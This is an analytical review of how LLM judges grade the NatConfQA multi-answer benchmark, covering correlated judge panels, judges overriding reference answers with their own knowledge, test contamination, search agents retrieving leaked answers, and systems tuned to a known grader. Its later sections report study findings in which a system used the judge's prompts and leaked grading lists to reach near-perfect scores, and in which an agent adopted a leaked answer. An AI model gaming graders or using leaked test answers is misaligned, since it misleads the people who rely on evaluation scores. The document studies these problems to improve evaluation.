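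Panels of judges can reduce errors peculiar to one model, but they help less when the judges make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges would be equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

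If every panel member receives the same ambiguous question, adding members won't resolve the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues also argue that methods for making judges more consistent, including panels, have no predictable effect on sensitivity. If all the members overlooked invented reconciliations, the panel would consistently accept them.

Researchers can also choose the prompt that agrees best with one set of human labels, then report its agreement with a separate set. The second set is needed because the chosen prompt may have fitted the first partly by luck. Li and colleagues tuned their panels this way, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for the final test. On the completeness of summaries, the tuned panels' correlation with human rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.48, compared with 0.44 for a fixed panel.

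The benefit did not always carry over to new material. When one dataset was left out of training and used for testing, the tuned panel beat the fixed one on all three datasets for relevance and on three of the four for agreement with the source, but did worse on the fourth, SummEval (0.63 against 0.68). A prompt tuned on climate and COVID-19 questions might fail on legal or historical ones.

Tuning the prompt also reproduces whatever criterion the human graders used. Because NatConfQA's grader looked for words such as "however", the prompt with the best agreement might be the one that best detects those words. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in four public datasets of paired responses. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. For NatConfQA, researchers could check how well a search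 for "however", "but" and similar words agrees with the human grades. If it agrees about as well as o4-mini does, agreement with those grades can't show that o4-mini understands the conflict.

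## When a judge's stored knowledge overrides the reference

A judge's verdicts depend on both its prompt and its *stored knowledge*, which is what it learned in training. This is usually harmless because the reference answer agrees with what the judge learned. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could accurately grade answers even to questions they had got wrong themselves, when given the reference.

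Conflicting answers are harder to grade. If the reference answers to a question are "yes" and "no", the judge must credit a response for including both, even when its stored knowledge strongly contradicts one of them. Suppose the question is whether vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19, and the judge's training favors "no". If the judge doesn't credit "yes", a response that reports both sides gets an answer recall of 1/2, the same as a response that gives only "no".

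### Swapping the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when the reference contradicts their stored knowledge. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. The thirteen judges were models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

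The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. A *random swap* used an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, here Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A *plausible swap* used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, here Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as the right answer.

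GPT-4o then wrote one response with the original answer and one with the replacement. Pairing each response with each reference gives four combinations, and a judge should accept a response only if it matches the reference in the prompt. The *accuracy gap* is the judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones.

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% in its ordinary version and from 99.0% to 85.2% in its reasoning version. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the right verdict for each pairing. (These figures don't average exactly to the overall ones, but the differences are under two points.)

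| Reference | Response | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct | 14.0% | 98.8% | 94.4% |

With swapped references, GPT-4o accepted 14% of the responses that matched the reference and 14.5% of those that didn't. Its verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether a response matched, so the earlier correction for judge errors can't fix them.

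The Qwen reasoning model usually accepted responses that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted about a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference. This mistake and GPT-4o's both favour what the judge learned in training, but GPT-4o's lowers the score of a response that matches the reference, while Qwen's raises the score of one that doesn't.

Lee and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better, and they regard the problem as a fundamental limitation of current judges. But three reasoning models, GPT-5 and the two from Qwen, had the smallest gaps on all four datasets with random swaps. The smaller Qwen reasoning model, with 4 billion parameters, still had a gap of 40 points on SciQ. NatConfQA's judge, o4-mini, is also a reasoning model, but it was not among the thirteen models tested.

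### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

To test whether judges do badly with swapped references simply because they follow grading instructions poorly, the researchers found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. On Natural Questions, the accuracy gap almost disappeared, so the judges could grade against a new reference when it matched their stored knowledge.

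This result is less decisive than it looks. The original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, so a judge that overrides references should have done worse with the original, giving a negative gap, but accuracy was nearly the same with both references. One possible explanation is that the judges favored their own answers only weakly. Another is that the original reference and the judge's answer were very close, as in a printed example where the reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer is "secularism".

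For questions about people, Lee and colleagues also compared famous and obscure replacements, using the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views and the 50 with the fewest. The gap was larger with famous replacements for every judge. For example, a judge's stored knowledge probably rules out Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it may contain nothing that rules out an obscure person.

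Gaps were small for questions about fast-changing facts and tended to be larger for questions about stable ones. This also fits the explanation, because a model has less reason to be confident about a fact that may have changed since its training. SciQ, which covers settled science, had larger gaps than the other datasets for most judges.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

The researchers tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The standard one was a widely used grading template from OpenAI. A firmer version added a warning that the reference "may differ from your own knowledge" and told the judge to use only the reference and the question. Another included worked examples with swapped references. The last two asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, one with a single run and the other with a majority vote over several runs. The table shows the accuracy gap in points,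 so lower is better.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Firmer instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The firmer instruction reduced the gap in every column, though only slightly for plausible swaps. The worked examples hardly helped, even though they showed the judge exactly this situation.

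Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but widened it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. A gap of 66.2 means accuracy with swapped references was at most 33.8%, below the 50% a judge would get by rejecting every response. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

To see why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge relied on its stored knowledge. In one, the reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response "incorrect". The researchers think that writing out the reasoning leads the judge to use its stored knowledge when the conflict with the reference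 is extreme. But random swaps on PopQA don't fit this pattern, because reasoning narrowed the gap there from 27.1 to 15.7 points.

The prompt template also had a large effect. GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points with the short prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues. Nobody has published a comparison of these prompts for the other twelve judges, so the firmer instruction might work better or worse with them.

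Telling a judge that the material is false can also backfire. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully sentences reported true, altered or fictional data. When told which kind of data a sentence came from, DeepSeek V4 Pro became more lenient, and its agreement with people fell from a weighted kappa of 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi K3's ratings hardly changed.

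Pushing judges to trust whatever they receive can also make them miss errors. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), judges checked whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. They could see both the old and new standards and, in some runs, an official-looking record of replacements. In 24 cases, the researchers had removed the relevant entry, so the record wrongly listed the old standard as in force. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of these outdated citations. With it, Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine.

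To measure recall, a multi-answer judge should accept the reference answers even if they contradict its stored knowledge. To measure precision, it has to read the passages carefully instead of relying on any summary or label that comes with them. A single instruction to trust the supplied material would not distinguish between these tasks.

### A judge told not to check facts

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studied a judge on material closer to multi-answer questions. The researchers took questions with conflicting answers from WikiContradict and ConflictingQA and wrote further passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge. GPT-4o then graded free-text responses with a modified version of WikiContradict's judge prompt.

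The prompt begins with an instruction not to "fact-check or rely on world knowledge". It can list several conflicting references, such as 115 and 117 for the age of the world's oldest living person. Multi-answer questions require the same kind of grading.

Two people graded 50 responses with the same instructions. Their kappa with each other was 0.90, while the average kappa between GPT-4o and a person was 0.79. If chance agreement were 50%, that difference would amount to only about three of the 50 responses. The researchers had tried several prompts and chosen the one whose grades agreed best with people's, so 0.79 may slightly overstate the agreement.

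The evidence that stored knowledge caused the disagreements comes from reading the cases. In the printed example, the question is whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference is "yes". The passage recommends sandpaper and motor oil, and the response repeats this advice. GPT-4o acknowledged that the response said home treatment was possible but marked the response incorrect because the methods were wrong and dangerous. The judge clearly didn't follow its instructions, but this may have been because the advice was harmful as much as because it was false. Health questions in NatConfQA could lead to the same behavior.

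A later version of the paper added GPT-5.2, and Sun and colleagues suggest that newer models may make the problem worse. They inferred this from how GPT-5.2 answered questions and never used it as a judge. Part of the evidence supports them. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its stored knowledge than with passages that agreed with it.

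But the other result they cite suggests the opposite. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage gave a plausible contradictory answer. A judge that over-relied on the text in the same way would be more likely to follow a false reference than to override it. GPT-5's small gaps in the swapped-reference experiment also count against the prediction.

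### Are swapped references too artificial?

Lee and colleagues say they needed artificial swaps to create conflicts they could control. The swaps produce references no annotator would write, such as one naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, so one could object that these failures would not occur in practice. Lee and colleagues argue that the failures are still the judge's errors, because its job is to grade against the reference even when the reference contradicts the judge's stored knowledge.

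The reply is right about what the judge's job is, and the experiment shows that some judges depart from it, but not how often they would do so on real questions. The standard template also had no instruction for handling a reference that looked wrong. When the firmer prompt added one, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ shrank by 14.6 points, so some of the original failure came from unclear instructions.

Plausible swaps are a better guide to natural conflicts, where both answers usually make sense. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's gaps ranged from 8.4 to 22.0 points across the four datasets, and the larger Qwen reasoning model's gaps never exceeded 3.5. But even a plausible swap replaces a settled fact with an error, whereas many disputes about climate or medicine have no settled answer. A judge may have weaker beliefs about such disputes, which would make it even less likely to override the reference.

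Overriding the reference is sometimes reasonable, because reference lists are incomplete. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives an example. The annotators took the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" to be about who plays the girl in the 2003 film, but the response said that the boy and girl have no names in the story. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the reference and accepted the response. This was its only error in 30 verdicts that the researchers checked, and they found the response hard to fault because it correctly answered a more obvious reading of the question.

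### Natural conflicts and newer judges

No published study appears to test whether judges override the reference when two naturally conflicting answers are both on the list. There also appear to be no swapped-reference results for judges released after GPT-5 (August 2025), though two studies from 2026 test newer judges on related tasks.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked four judges to label 150 claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. People had collected conflicting evidence for every claim. Mistral Small 4 wrongly chose a side for 21.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra for 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b for 48.0%. They made these errors even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use.

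In many of these cases the judge could identify both sides. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, GPT-5.6 Terra quoted evidence for each side in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. A judge with this habit might notice both answers in a response and still credit only one, though checking whether a response contains an answer is a different task from deciding whether a claim is true. Stored knowledge may not be the reason the judges picked a side. They also did so for many claims that lacked evidence, which suggests a general reluctance to leave a question open.

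The study by Kochelka and colleagues is more reassuring. It used obscure facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of them altered to be false. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi K3 rated sentences based on altered data only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated them 0.18 points lower. Neither judge was harsher than people on sentences that contradicted its stored knowledge. Still, Kimi overrated sentences from true data by 0.35 points and those from altered data by 0.16, so it slightly favoured the truth. The judges probably had little stored knowledge of such obscure facts, and the effect could be larger for well-known ones.

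NatConfQA's lenient prompt for answer recall should give some protection against such overrides. A judge has less reason to consider the truth when it checks whether an answer appears in a response than when it decides whether the response is correct, as judges did in the swapped-reference experiment.

Researchers could check this with NatConfQA's 180 conflicting yes-or-no questions. They would first ask the judge to answer each question without any passages. They would then take responses that people marked as including both "yes" and "no", and count how often the judge finds its own answer and how often it finds the other one. If it found the other answer clearly less often, stored knowledge would be affecting the scores, and might also explain some of the answers that o4-mini missed and the human grader found.

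## Test material in the training data

Some of a model's stored knowledge may come from the test material itself. NatConfQA draws on Wikipedia, abstracts from CORD-19 (a public collection of coronavirus papers) and two fact-checking collections from 2020 and 2021. All of this was online years before Nachshoni and colleagues tested their eight models in 2025, so they could not rule out that some of it was in the models' training data.

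### What the models may have seen

The passages are the test material most likely to appear in the training data, since developers routinely train on Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. A model trained on these passages may be able to reproduce the facts in them without being able to predict which ones the annotators would ask about.

The claims and their labels would help a model more. CLIMATE-FEVER labels a claim "disputed" if some evidence supports it and some refutes it. A model trained on those files could have learned which claims are disputed, and that is much of what the conflict scores measure.

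The finished questions, reference answers and conflicting pairs became public with the 2025 paper, so the eight models almost certainly hadn't seen them. Newer models may have, because the dataset is on GitHub. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways such material reaches a model, including scraped repository files, blog posts that discuss the questions, and fine-tuning data with similar questions.

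Popular tests often overlap with training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. NatConfQA is less popular, so fewer copies of its questions probably exist, but its sources are widely available.

### Why memory can lower a score

Contamination could lower scores when answers conflict, as well as inflate them, which is the usual concern. The effects in this table are inferences from the scoring rules, not experimental results.

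| What the model has memorised | Answer recall | Conflict recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers | Rises, even if the model ignores the passages | Rises only if the response also presents them as conflicting |
| The majority answer only | Falls if the response leaves out the other answer | Falls |
| That the claim is disputed | Probably rises | Rises |

Memory can also lower answer precision, because a memorised answer that isn't in the passages counts as an error.

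*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the choice between memory and passages with a formula. The model picks the answer *y* with the highest value of

λ × *s*ₘ(*y*) + (1 − λ) × *s*ₚ(*y*),

where *s*ₘ is the answer's score without the passages, *s*ₚ is its score with them, and λ is the weight on memory. If memory favours "no" by two points and the passages favour "yes" by one, the model answers "no" whenever λ is above 1/3. The formula always selects a single answer, so it describes the most common error on NatConfQA, choosing one side, better than it describes a good response.

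Models tend to rely more on memory for well-known facts. In one test from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a model followed a contradictory document over what it had learned about obscure facts 84.6% of the time, even though it had just given its own answer. Models probably rely on memory more for NatConfQA's general questions about climate and COVID-19 than for those about, say, the rate of ice loss in Greenland.

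Sun and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model's stored knowledge keeps it from giving other answers. They first identified the stored answers of six models by asking each the same question in several wordings. In one task, the model then had to report both its own answer and a contradictory one from a passage. All six models performed worse when the passage conflicted with their stored knowledge, on every kind of task except copying a sentence from the passage. But this knowledge could have come from anywhere, so the result doesn't show what training on the test itself would do.

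A direct experiment would train otherwise identical models with and without the test material. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used this design for mathematics problems in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, varying model size and the number of copies of the test in the training data. The same design would work for NatConfQA, with separate experiments for the passages, the labelled claims and the finished questions.

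### Looking for traces of the test

The easiest check is to ask the questions without the passages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a test of web search, and found that one model, without searching, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This doesn't show that the model had seen the test, because it could have worked out the answers from general knowledge.

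The check is even harder to interpret for NatConfQA. A model with no knowledge of the topics could answer "some sources say yes and others say no" and get full recall on all 180 conflicting yes-or-no questions. The 89 wh-questions would be more informative, because a model is unlikely to guess a pair of answers such as 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C.

Other methods look for signs that a model has memorised a text. One gives it the start of the text and measures how much of the rest it reproduces word for word. Another, Min-K% probability, looks at the tokens the model found hardest to predict. If *E* is the set containing the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

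(1 ÷ |*E*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in *E*.

For example, if a text has ten tokens and K is 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the score is −3.80. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41, which suggests that the text was in the training data, because even its least likely tokens were fairly predictable. But a clichéd text also scores high, whether or not it was in the training data.

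A newer method, CoDeC, shows the model other examples from the same dataset before the text being tested. These examples usually make the text easier to predict if the dataset is new to the model, but they help less and may interfere if the model has memorised the dataset. The score is the share of texts that become harder to predict.

CoDeC needs the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a version that needs only the model's output. They ask for the next token with and without the examples and find the positions where the prediction changes between right and wrong. The score is the share of those changes that go from right to wrong. In a patent document that a small model had trained on, the examples corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, for a score of 0.85. In one from 2025,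 they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09.

Lau and colleagues compared these methods on 11 open models whose training data is known. The AUC in the table is the chance that a dataset the model trained on scores higher than one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of training datasets detected when the method wrongly flags 5% of the others.

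| Method | AUC | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictability of the text | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K% probability | 0.599 | 13.4% |
| Completing the text word for word | 0.732 | Not given |
| Predictability adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.759 | 14.7% |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 69.8% |
| Lau and colleagues' version | 0.952 | 89.3% |

The last two results look excellent, but all the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so the methods could partly be detecting differences in topic or style. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

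Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran a harder test. Using the training and test portions of the same collections, they checked whether each method could identify which portion a model had trained on. CoDeC flagged both portions every time, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28. This method combines several memorisation signals and tests statistically whether they are stronger in the suspect texts than in similar texts the model has never seen. Across all their experiments, which also covered a third method and other datasets, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

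LLM Dataset Inference would be difficult to apply to NatConfQA, which has 677 questions. Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts from each of the two sets being compared to train the classifier, and at least 1,000 more for the statistical test. Someone would also have to write a comparable set of questions that no model had seen.

The methods are weaker still on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tried theirs on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the models usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text, which made the results unusable. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the results did not clearly separate datasets the models had probably been trained on from new ones. A negative result on such a model is poor evidence that a test was absent from its training data.

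Researchers can also search the training data when it is public. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches open collections of training text for test items and accepts new tests from the community, so anyone could submit NatConfQA. But exact matching misses reworded copies, and a match in an open collection doesn't prove that a closed model trained on it.

### Newer questions and altered facts

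Another approach is to compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each of which depends on facts from the 90 days before it was written. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp.

A gap like this could also mean that the new questions are harder, but that is less likely because people needed about the same effort to solve each set. Matching new questions this closely to NatConfQA would be difficult, because research on COVID-19 in 2020 was unusually contradictory and no recent topic may be comparable.

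Researchers can also alter facts in the passages. If they replaced 0.45 °C with 0.52 °C and 0.8 °C with 0.91 °C throughout, a model that still answered 0.8 °C would have taken it from memory. The altered facts have to be believable. One model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder. Sun and colleagues wrote a passage that attributed them to the gravity of Mars instead, which is a fair test of whether the model follows its source. They also wrote one that attributed them to a dance party, which a sensible reader would reject.

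Altering facts doesn't work for yes-or-no questions whose passages conflict, because reversing every passage still leaves "yes" and "no" as the reference answers. A better test would be to remove all the passages on one side. A model that relied on the passages would then give only the remaining answer, while one that had memorised the dispute might still give both. This test wouldn't require any invented text, but someone would need to check that the remaining passages don't mention the other side.

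### When a search tool finds the test

The standard version of NatConfQA supplies the passages, so the model can't look up the answers. A system answering the same questions with web access could find the dataset online.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three research agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent discarded its own calculation and adopted the answer it had found.

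When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. There were so few of these questions that this would change the overall score by at most about half a point. Papers and blogs also reproduce test questions, so blocking one site doesn't solve the problem.

Older tests leak more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical tests and found that an agent from Alibaba retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam, MedQA. But the agent's accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so heavy leakage doesn't always raise scores much.

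Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage can inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure seems too high. It appears to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where its search results contained no links to test material. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can account for at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the questions with such links and those without.

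Their categories would also need changing for a multi-answer test. They count finding the article from which a question was written as a leak, but for a question about conflicting research, finding that article is the task. Finding CLIMATE-FEVER's labels or NatConfQA's list of conflicting pairs would be a leak, and would probably raise both answer recall and conflict recall.

### When a system knows how it will be graded

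A system can also get a high score because its developers know the grading material. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could help. They used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC evaluation. For each request, assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets without help from a language model. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether each report contained the nuggets and whether its citations supported its sentences.

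The researchers built Crucible, a system that imitates this procedure. It writes its own list of nuggets, finds sentences in the retrieved documents that cover them, and assembles those sentences into a report. The researchers then gave Crucible two kinds of inside information.

First, Crucible used the judge's own prompts to discard sentences before submitting the report. Filtering out sentences with weak citations raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. Filtering by nuggets raised the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%, but generally lowered nugget recall because the reports lost some useful sentences.

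Next, they replaced Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' list. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. With both the list and the judge's prompts, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

The second experiment simulates the extreme case of a complete leak, but a system may be able to guess part of the list. In a report about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible independently came up with one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

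It is less clear how much the reports improved for a human reader. The researchers compared only two reports themselves and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy. Results from TREC 2025 suggest that the judge overstates the benefit. With citation filtering, automatic citation scores were between 0.97 and 0.99. Human scores for different versions of the system ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, but they were for a different task in the evaluation, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

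Developers could optimise for NatConfQA in the same way, because its reference answers and judge prompts are public. They could run the judge's conflict question on each draft and rewrite the draft until the answer was "yes". This might make the response clearer for readers, or only add phrases that o4-mini accepts.

NatConfQA's reference answers may also be easier to guess than the TREC nuggets, because its annotators saw a language model's suggestions. Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a model's suggestion first tend to accept it. Dietz proposes that people choose the important information themselves and that models help only with wording and matching. This is a sensible division of labour, but Dietz's tool is a prototype, and the paper reports no measurements of how well it works.

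### Judges related to the models they grade

The test material may also be in a judge's training data. If o4-mini learned from CLIMATE-FEVER that a claim is disputed, it might report a conflict without finding one in the passages, which would raise conflict precision. Nobody has tested this possibility on NatConfQA.

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small models, each on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three larger models then judged which copy gave better answers.

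Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons that copy *i* wins with judge *j*, where copy 1 learned from judge 1 and copy 2 from judge 2. *A*ᵢ is the average of copy *i*'s two win rates. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(*W*₁₁ − *A*₁) ÷ *A*₁ + (*W*₂₂ − *A*₂) ÷ *A*₂].

If each copy wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. A score of 0 means the judges show no such favouritism on average.

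The score was 23.6% for the copies of Mistral 7B that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series by the same developers. The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect, with a score of about 0. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, so the bias probably came from shared style and formatting. Rewriting responses to remove these features reduced the bias.

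In NatConfQA, o4-mini grades two other OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o. With the default prompt, o3 had the highest conflict recall and GPT-4o the lowest, so o4-mini doesn't favour every OpenAI model. It scored o3 21 points higher than the human grader did and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 points higher, but the sample is so small that the difference between these gaps could easily be chance.

NatConfQA's judge also has less room for favouritism because it checks for specific answers instead of choosing a preferred response. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Using a judge from a developer with no models in the test would still be a simple precaution. In Li and colleagues' experiments, telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

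### What the remedies cost

Fresh questions are the most direct remedy, but they have to be replaced regularly because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a later web crawl may include a test that is uncontaminated today. Annotating NatConfQA took 52 hours at about $14 an hour, or roughly $730, which is cheap enough to repeat. But fact-checkers had already gathered the conflicting evidence, and new questions would require that work again too.

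Fresh questions would also change the kind of conflict being tested. LiveBrowseComp avoids well-known events and accepts only questions with a single, stable answer, which excludes genuine disputes. A multi-answer version would have to drop the single-answer rule. Many of its conflicts would probably be between early reports and later corrections, because research disagreements often take longer than 90 days to develop.

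Realistic test questions can stay in use for longer if the test set is private. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms on which developers submit their systems without seeing the grading material. Access controls on a downloadable dataset are weaker because anyone with access can upload a copy, as Han and colleagues note. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could identify the debatable labels for sea level and Greenland's ice only because NatConfQA is public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a sample with its labels, keep the rest private, and have several independent annotators check the private part.

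Altering facts in existing passages takes less work than writing new questions, and researchers can generate a different version for each test. It is also the least realistic option, because the passages are no longer accurate. A model may score low because it relied on memory, or because it recognised a false statement and declined to repeat it. Altered passages are therefore better suited to a small diagnostic test than to replacing NatConfQA's real passages.
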